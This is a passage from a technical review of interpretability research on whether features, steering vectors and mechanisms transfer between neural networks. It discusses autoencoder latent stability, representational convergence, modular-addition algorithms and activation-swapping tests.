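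Ghosh and colleagues studied how the recovery of latents depends on the amount of training data. They trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B with 5 to 50 million tokens and compared each with a version trained on 500 million. For each latent in a smaller run, they searched for a partner in the larger run, once by comparing encoder vectors and once by comparing decoder vectors. A latent counted as recovered if both searches found the same partner and both cosine similarities were above 0.7.

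| Training tokens | BatchTopK, same partner | BatchTopK, recovered | ReLU, same partner | ReLU, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 76% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 83% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 85% | 47% |

The autoencoders trained on little data reconstructed activations almost as well as the full version, so good reconstruction doesn't mean that individual latents are stable. Two latents can also respond to different things even when the matching finds the same partner twice. In one matched pair with moderate cosines, the latent from the small run responded to medical topics, while its partner responded to mathematical expressions and code.

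These figures may even overstate the agreement between different seeds. In two of the three matched pairs that the paper describes, both latents have the same index in their dictionaries. This would be very unlikely by chance, and it suggests that the runs started from the same weights.

The results are also a reason to be cautious about individual latents in shared dictionaries. SharedSAE's main run used 3.9 million matched positions, fewer than the smallest run here. The crosscoders for Llama and Qwen used 100 million pairs, but they had eight times as many latents as the BatchTopK autoencoder.

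More data won't necessarily make the dictionaries identical. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the latents converge under certain conditions, one of which is that there is a single best dictionary, which may not exist. For example, if some activations vary evenly within a plane, a dictionary can reconstruct them equally well with two perpendicular directions or with the same two directions turned by 45 degrees. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents contribute little to the reconstruction and cluster in small subspaces that reappear between seeds. Comparing these subspaces may therefore be more reliable than matching latents one to one.

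The practical control is to train two dictionaries on the same model, as Ognev and colleagues did for Qwen3, and compare the agreement between different models with the agreement between those two dictionaries, rather than with a perfect score.

### Do models converge at all?

The same controls matter in a wider dispute about whether neural networks are becoming more alike. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. One reason it gives is that fewer representations can support many tasks than a few, so more general models have less room to differ. If this is right, maps between models should become more accurate as models improve.

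*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) compared 78 image models and found that the more capable ones were more alike. It also compared language models given captions with image models given the matching pictures, and found that the better a language model was at predicting text, the more often its nearest neighbours matched those of the image models. The paper also cites earlier stitching results, but these are weaker support now that stitching is known to succeed without shared information. With CKA, the paper found only a very weak trend, as *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes.

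When Gröger and colleagues used shuffled pairs to correct the scores, the trend largely disappeared for measures of overall structure such as CKA. The correction preserved agreement on nearest neighbours but removed agreement on the distances to them. They therefore propose the narrower hypothesis that networks converge on which inputs are close to each other.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) argues that even this is too strong for images and text. The original comparison used only 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions, so an item's ten nearest neighbours make up about 1 percent of the collection. For a captioned picture of a car, the nearest neighbour in both models may be another car because the collection contains nothing closer. In a larger collection, the nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose for the image model, but a caption about the same make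 for the language model.

When the collection was enlarged to 15 million pairs, agreement on the ten nearest neighbours fell from 13.5 percent to 0.8 percent. Agreement stayed stable when the neighbourhood grew with the collection, staying at 1 percent of its size, so the models do share broad categories. Captions that leave out visual details could explain part of the difference, but longer captions stopped helping at 100 to 250 words.

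One of their results fits this account less well. Within a single class of pictures, image and text models reached 77 to 85 percent of the agreement found between image models, but only 51 to 58 percent for the ordering across all classes. If the disagreement were mainly about fine details, one would expect the lower figures within a class.

Language models agree with each other much more than with image models. In the larger collections, agreement on neighbours stayed at 35 to 62 percent for pairs of models that take the same kind of input. Six language models from different families also ordered the similarities between captions within a class almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. So the fact that text and image models don't agree at a fine level is little reason to doubt transfer between language models.

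Researchers still disagree about how fine-grained the match between language models is. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports strong agreement in the overall pattern of distances between sentences but weaker agreement about each sentence's neighbourhood. Gröger and colleagues seem to have found the reverse, but their local result is for images and text, and they used different measures. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that global and local measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale. For example, two models can agree on a sentence's ten nearest neighbours but disagree about how far away they are.

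## What a successful transfer shows about shared mechanisms

Suppose a carried vector works in the target model and has passed these controls. It's tempting to conclude that the two models work the same way, but that could mean several things, and some need much stronger evidence than others:

1. Both models encode the property linearly.
2. The map pairs the property's direction in the source model with its direction in the target model.
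3. The target's later layers respond to the carried direction as the source's later layers respond to the original.
4. Both models compute the property in the same way.
5. The whole circuits match, so every step from input to output has a counterpart in the other model.

Training a separate probe in each model is enough to show that both encode a property linearly, without any map between them. If a probe trained in the source model also works in the target after being transferred through a map, the map matches the two models' directions at least well enough to recover the source model's probe score from the target's activations. Steering along a direction tests how later layers respond to it. To learn how a model computes the property, researchers have to intervene on the earlier steps that lead to it, and to compare whole circuits, they have to do this for every step in both models.

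Evidence for a stronger claim on this list doesn't necessarily support the weaker ones. A vector that steers well can be a poor probe, and Sadeghi and Becker found that different directions worked best for steering and probing in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

Steering can show at most that the two models' later layers respond similarly to the vector. A vector added after layer 14, for example, doesn't change the output of the first 14 layers, so the result can't depend on how those layers would normally compute the property.

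Most experiments also measure only one behaviour. Two models could both switch to German through quite different later computations, with different side effects. Murphy and Brostow compare side effects much more broadly, but their correlations still allow for some differences. The effects of SharedSAE's latents also matched less clearly than their meanings.

### Same features, different computations

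Two models can encode the same feature but compute it differently. For example, let *a* be 1 if a text is in German and 0 otherwise, and let *b* be 1 if it is a question and 0 otherwise. Suppose two models both use *c*, which is 1 only for German questions.

Model A computes it directly, as *c* = ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1). Model B first computes *u*, which is 1 if the text is not German or not a question:

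*u* = ReLU(2 − *a* − *b*) − ReLU(1 − *a* − *b*).

It then sets *c* = 1 − *u* and subtracts *u*, which it no longer uses, from the residual stream. At the next layer, both streams hold exactly (*a*, *b*, *c*).

| *a* | *b* | *c* in model A | *u* in model B | *c* in model B | *c* in model B if *u* is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
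| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A linear map between these streams fits perfectly, and a crosscoder needs only three latents, all shared. If the later layers are the same, adding (0, 0, 1) has the same effect in both models, and stitching the models together does not reduce performance. But setting *u* to zero before model B uses it makes B process every text as a German question. Model A has no step that uses *u*, so the same intervention cannot be applied to it.

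Comparing the models at an earlier layer might reveal the difference. Suppose model B has computed *u* and model A still holds only *a* and *b*. If all four combinations of *a* and *b* are equally common, the best linear map from A explains only two thirds of the variance in *u*. But if A has already computed *c*, the map can predict *u* perfectly as 1 − *c*, and the comparison doesn't reveal the difference.

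Steering along *a* before either model has computed *c* can also help tell the two formulas apart, because both models then compute *c* from the changed value. If a strong push raises *a* to 2 on a German question, model A gets *c* = 2 and model B gets *c* = 1. The push has to take *a* beyond its normal range, since the two formulas agree on every ordinary text.

### Clocks and pizzas

Modular addition is a real example of this problem. The task is to add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, as on a 12-hour clock, where 8 + 6 = 2. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (*The Clock and the Pizza*, 2023) trained small transformers to do this with 59 numbers instead of 12. The networks usually learned to place the numbers around circles, but then seemed to use the circles in two different ways. Researchers now disagree about how different the networks are.

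The "clock" algorithm adds angles. On a 12-hour clock, 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180 degrees. These add up to 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60 degrees, the position of 2. Adding angles this way requires multiplying coordinates, which attention can do.

The "pizza" algorithm averages the two points instead. The midpoint between 8 and 6 lies at 210 degrees. For 1 + 1, which also makes 2, it lies at 30 degrees, on the same line through the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network only has to find the line on which the midpoint lies. An absolute value is enough for this, because it treats both ends of a line alike. However, the midpoints of 1 and 7 and of 2 and 8 are both at the centre, so a single circle can't distinguish these sums. Networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. One pizza network was 33 percent accurate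 with one circle and 91 percent with three.

The score of the correct answer depends on how far apart the two inputs are in the pizza algorithm but not in the clock algorithm. For a network with constant attention, the pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variance in the output scores from one circle, and the clock formula explained 75 percent. Zhong and colleagues also measured how small changes to each input's embedding affected the output. The effects of the two inputs had an average cosine similarity of 0.99 in this network and 0.33 in one with ordinary attention. One would expect this if the constant-attention network averaged points and the other multiplied coordinates.

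If two such networks used the same circles, a rotation would line up their embeddings perfectly. That would show that they encode the numbers in the same way, but they could still use different methods to add them.

A later paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), disputes this contrast and treats the clock and the pizza as two versions of one strategy. Each neuron responds to a group of numbers that are close together on its circle, and combining several groups leaves one answer. This resembles finding a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. McCracken and colleagues compare the two versions to programs that use the same search method but store their data differently.

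Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the clock doesn't arise in practice. In the published clock and pizza networks, they examined the inputs to the neurons just after attention, where the two algorithms should differ. In both networks, the inputs to neurons of the same frequency formed a flat disc, as averaging predicts, and two dimensions explained more than 99 percent of their variance. The two architectures also gave nearly indistinguishable results across hundreds of newly trained networks.

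This is better evidence than a comparison of embeddings or answers because it concerns an intermediate step. But it is still an inference about an algorithm from the shape of the activations at one layer, and a shared shape doesn't by itself explain why the two networks' outputs responded so differently to changes in their inputs. The networks could also share a general strategy but differ in the arithmetic that carries it out, so whether they "compute the sum in the same way" depends on the level of detail.

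### Why transfer can fail between models with the same mechanism

The circles also show how transfer can fail between networks that use the same algorithm. A network places the number *t* at an angle of 360*kt*/59 degrees, where the frequency *k* determines the order of the numbers around the circle. Suppose one network has a single circle with *k* = 17 and another has a single circle with *k* = 21. Sine waves with these frequencies are uncorrelated over the 59 numbers, so a linear map from one network's embeddings to the other's explains none of the variance. When McCracken and colleagues relabel the numbers to give every neuron a frequency of 1, neurons from the different architectures look alike.

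Language models can fail the test for more ordinary reasons:

- The map may be poor in the direction that matters, as with the Greek steering vector that worked natively in both Gemma models but didn't survive the transfer.
- The feature may not be a single direction. A circle takes two dimensions, so carrying one direction transfers only part of it.
- One dictionary may have a latent for food where the other has separate latents for fruit, meat and bread. None of the three matches the first latent well, although together they might cover it.
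- The models may do the same work at different depths. If the target model computes the property five layers after the chosen one, the property isn't there yet for the map to find.

It isn't clear how often features in language models are nonlinear. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that stores a variable nonlinearly and uses it in its computation, though it mentions features that need several dimensions and small recurrent networks that store sequences nonlinearly. Since most methods look only for linear features, I wouldn't take the lack of examples as strong evidence that there are none.

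A failed transfer is more informative if each model's own vector for the concept works, the same map transfers other concepts of similar rarity, and neighbouring layers do no better. Even then, the target model may have the concept but represent it differently.

### The case for weak universality

Strong universality is the idea that all good models learn the same representations. Chen and colleagues consider this unlikely and argue for a weaker version, in which models of different sizes trained on the same data share many features. Their evidence is that stitched models still predict text fairly well, that autoencoders transferred from the smaller model speed up autoencoder training on the larger one, and that some features with known functions keep those functions in the larger model.

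The functional evidence is more mixed than the summary suggests. For example, attention-deactivation features should lie largely in directions that have little direct effect on the output. On Chen and colleagues' measure of this property, the feature they transferred scored 0.27 in GPT-2 small and 0.77 in GPT-2 medium. The feature's makeup clearly changed a lot, although they count the property as preserved.

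*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* proposes why linear maps should work. It assumes that each text *x* has a vector *z*(*x*) in one large, universal feature space. Each model has room for only part of this space, so apart from constant offsets, the source model's activation is *Sz*(*x*) and the target's is *Tz*(*x*), where *S* and *T* are matrices that reduce the number of dimensions. The map from source to target is then *TS*⁺, where *S*⁺ is the pseudoinverse of *S*, the closest such a matrix has to an inverse.

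This map is exact only if the source model keeps everything about *z*(*x*) that the target model uses. *S* discards some dimensions, and *S*⁺ can't restore them. The argument also assumes that both models use the same features with the same strength on every text. A linear map follows almost immediately from these assumptions, so most of the work is showing that they hold.

As evidence, the paper compares the decoder vectors of two published autoencoders, one for Gemma 2 2B and one for Gemma 2 9B. A linear map between the two sets of vectors had a lower error than a map between random matrices of the same size. However, the comparison pairs vectors by their position in each dictionary, and the autoencoders were trained separately, so there is no reason to expect the same order in both. The error could also be lower just because the vectors in each dictionary share an average direction, which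 random vectors lack. It would be more convincing to match latents by when they fire, then fit the map on some pairs and test it on others.

Both papers study models from one family with the same tokenizer, so shared training data could explain much of the similarity. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether shared data is necessary. It compares small models each trained on a single language, with different tokenizers and no common training text. For nine languages, the average CKA between models was 0.78 on translated sentences and 0.17 on shuffled pairs. A rotation fitted on about 4,000 translated sentences matched a new sentence to its translation 89 percent of the time. Similar representations therefore don't require the same data or tokens, which is more than the linear transferability hypothesis predicts.

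None of this says how the models compute what they represent. The two models in the German question example fit the universal-space theory perfectly.

A steering vector can also have effects that depend on the particular model. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) study how a model prompted to love owls can pass on that preference through sequences of numbers it writes. A copy of the model trained on those numbers also comes to prefer owls, but the effect mostly disappears if the second model isn't closely related to the first. They find that the prompt acts much like a steering vector and that the copy learns a similar vector from the numbers.

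They propose that such a vector has a meaning that other models can share, such as liking owls, but also has arbitrary effects on unrelated text, such as changing which numbers the model tends to write. To test this, they derived vectors for ten animal preferences and emotions in Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B. They then steered each model with its own vector and measured whether it got better at predicting text that one of the models had written under the corresponding prompt. Steering reliably helped a model predict its own text, but it made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's numbers. It did help two closely related OLMo models predict each other's text.

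This suggests that two native vectors for the same trait can agree on the trait and differ elsewhere. It isn't direct evidence about carried vectors, because the researchers didn't fit a map. The test may also not be very sensitive, since steering OLMo had no effect on how well it predicted Qwen's ordinary text about the traits, where the shared meaning should have helped. A useful next step would be to carry Qwen's vector into OLMo and check whether OLMo predicts Qwen's numbers better. If it predicted only the text about owls better, that would show that the map carries the shared meaning and loses the rest.

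### Swapping activations and checking the result

Steering experiments usually measure whether a behaviour becomes more common. A stricter test is to predict the exact answer a model should give after a change. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, a method for doing this within one network. Researchers propose an algorithm with named variables and learn a rotation of the network's activations that gives each variable its own coordinates. They then replace one variable's coordinates with those from another input and check whether the output matches the algorithm's prediction. The share of correct predictions is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

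Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, extends this to two networks. Let *x* be an activation from the source network and *y* one from the target. Each network has its own learned rotation, *R* for the source and *Q* for the target, and *D* is a matrix that keeps the coordinates of the variable and sets the others to zero. With two networks of equal width, the new target activation is

*y*′ = *Q*⁻¹((*I* − *D*)*Qy* + *DRx*).

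Here *I* is the identity matrix, so *I* − *D* keeps everything about the target activation except the variable.

In Grant's main task, a network receives between 1 and 20 objects and must produce the same number of response tokens. If the source has counted five objects and the target three, the target should produce five responses after the swap. Training includes swaps in both directions and within each network, and Grant reports accuracy for the direction that works worst.

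Swapping the count between a recurrent network and a transformer worked badly, even though their hidden states appeared fairly similar under CKA. The recurrent network keeps a running count in its hidden state. The transformer recomputes the count from the earlier tokens at every step, so changing the count in one of its hidden states doesn't change what it does next. The swap therefore showed that the two networks use similar information differently, a difference that CKA didn't detect.

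Swapping is also a stricter test than stitching. Between two recurrent networks, a stitching map limited to two dimensions worked almost perfectly, while the swap needed about four. Grant explains that stitching replaces the whole activation, so the map only has to produce one activation that works for each answer. The map can also use information that the source network never uses.

Zhou and colleagues tried a similar test on factual knowledge. They ran the English model on a sentence such as "The capital of Spain is" and took its activations at the name of the country. After rotating them, they put them in place of the activations for another country in, say, the German model. They counted a success if the probability of the English sentence's answer, Madrid in this case, went up. The table gives the range over five target languages:

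| What replaces the target's activations | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The target model's own activations for the other country | 76–98% |
| Rotated English activations | 66–85% |
| Random activations with the same mean and covariance | about 50% |
| English activations without the rotation | below 50% |

The researchers had fitted the rotation on whole sentences, not on country names or capitals, so this result is good evidence that the rotation pairs information in the two models. They also tested seven kinds of fact between English and German. The rotated activations worked better than the random ones for all seven, but the difference was clear only for the four with the most examples.

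Any rise in Madrid's probability counts as a success, even if the model's answer doesn't change. The researchers also chose the starting layer for the replacement separately for each language, partly by how well it worked, though they used a fixed layer in the test with seven kinds of fact. More importantly, they replaced the activations at every layer from the starting layer on. If the English model has already retrieved "Madrid" at the word "Spain", the German model only has to pass it on, so the result doesn't show that the two models look up capitals in the same way.

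Swapping tests whether models share a computation only if researchers apply it to the computation's intermediate steps. In the German question example, swapping *c* works perfectly, and only a test of *u* reveals the difference. To run such a test, researchers need a specific hypothesis about what the intermediate steps are.

### When the map can do the computation itself

Even a perfect score on a swapping test is little evidence of a shared mechanism if the map is flexible enough. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without limits on the map, almost any network can be aligned with any algorithm for the same task.

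The main assumptions are that the network solves the task, that different inputs always give different activations, and that for each possible output, every layer has an activation that leads to it. A flexible enough map can then identify the input from the activation and calculate the value that the algorithm's variable should have. After a swap, it can produce an activation that makes the network give the answer the algorithm predicts, even if the network never computed the variable.

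Sutter and colleagues show that this also happens in practice. They used sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and the model has to complete the sentence with the recipient's name. The proposed algorithm has one variable, the order in which the names appear. With a nonlinear map, they reached 100 percent interchange intervention accuracy on Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. They measured this accuracy on new examples of the same kind as the training data, so a held-out test set is not enough to rule out the problem.

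Linear maps gave more sensible results. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, their accuracy rose during training roughly along with the model's own ability, and approached 100 percent only at the end. But in a small network trained to compare two pairs of inputs, linear maps worked in the early layers and did much worse in the third, while nonlinear maps worked almost perfectly in all three. Perhaps the third layer still contained the variables in a nonlinear form, which a linear map would miss, or perhaps the nonlinear map recreated them. Swapping accuracy alone can't distinguish these possibilities, which is the dilemma the paper's title refers to.

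The same reasoning should apply to a map between two models, with the source model in the role of the algorithm. Results that depend on nonlinear translation, such as Oozeer and colleagues' transfers with an autoencoder, therefore need stronger controls than results from a rotation. One good control is to repeat the test with a randomly initialised target model. The proof doesn't cover linear maps, but a linear map can still do too much of the computation itself when there are only a few possible answers, as in the experiments that stitched together digit and colour networks.

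The proof shows that a suitable map exists, but researchers may not be able to learn it from limited data, and it may not work on very different inputs. It is therefore useful to fit the map on one task and test it on another, as Zhou and colleagues did. Reporting results for several kinds of map, from a plain rotation to more flexible ones, also helps readers see how flexible a map must be to produce the agreement.

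Restricting the map doesn't make the proposed algorithm unique. Sutter and colleagues cite earlier work in which several algorithms fitted the same network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) adds that swapping tests assume different variables occupy separate parts of the activation, which may not hold in real networks. If two variables overlap, swapping one also changes the other, and the test can fail for the right algorithm. Testing two competing algorithms on inputs where they predict different answers is therefore more informative than checking that one of them fits.
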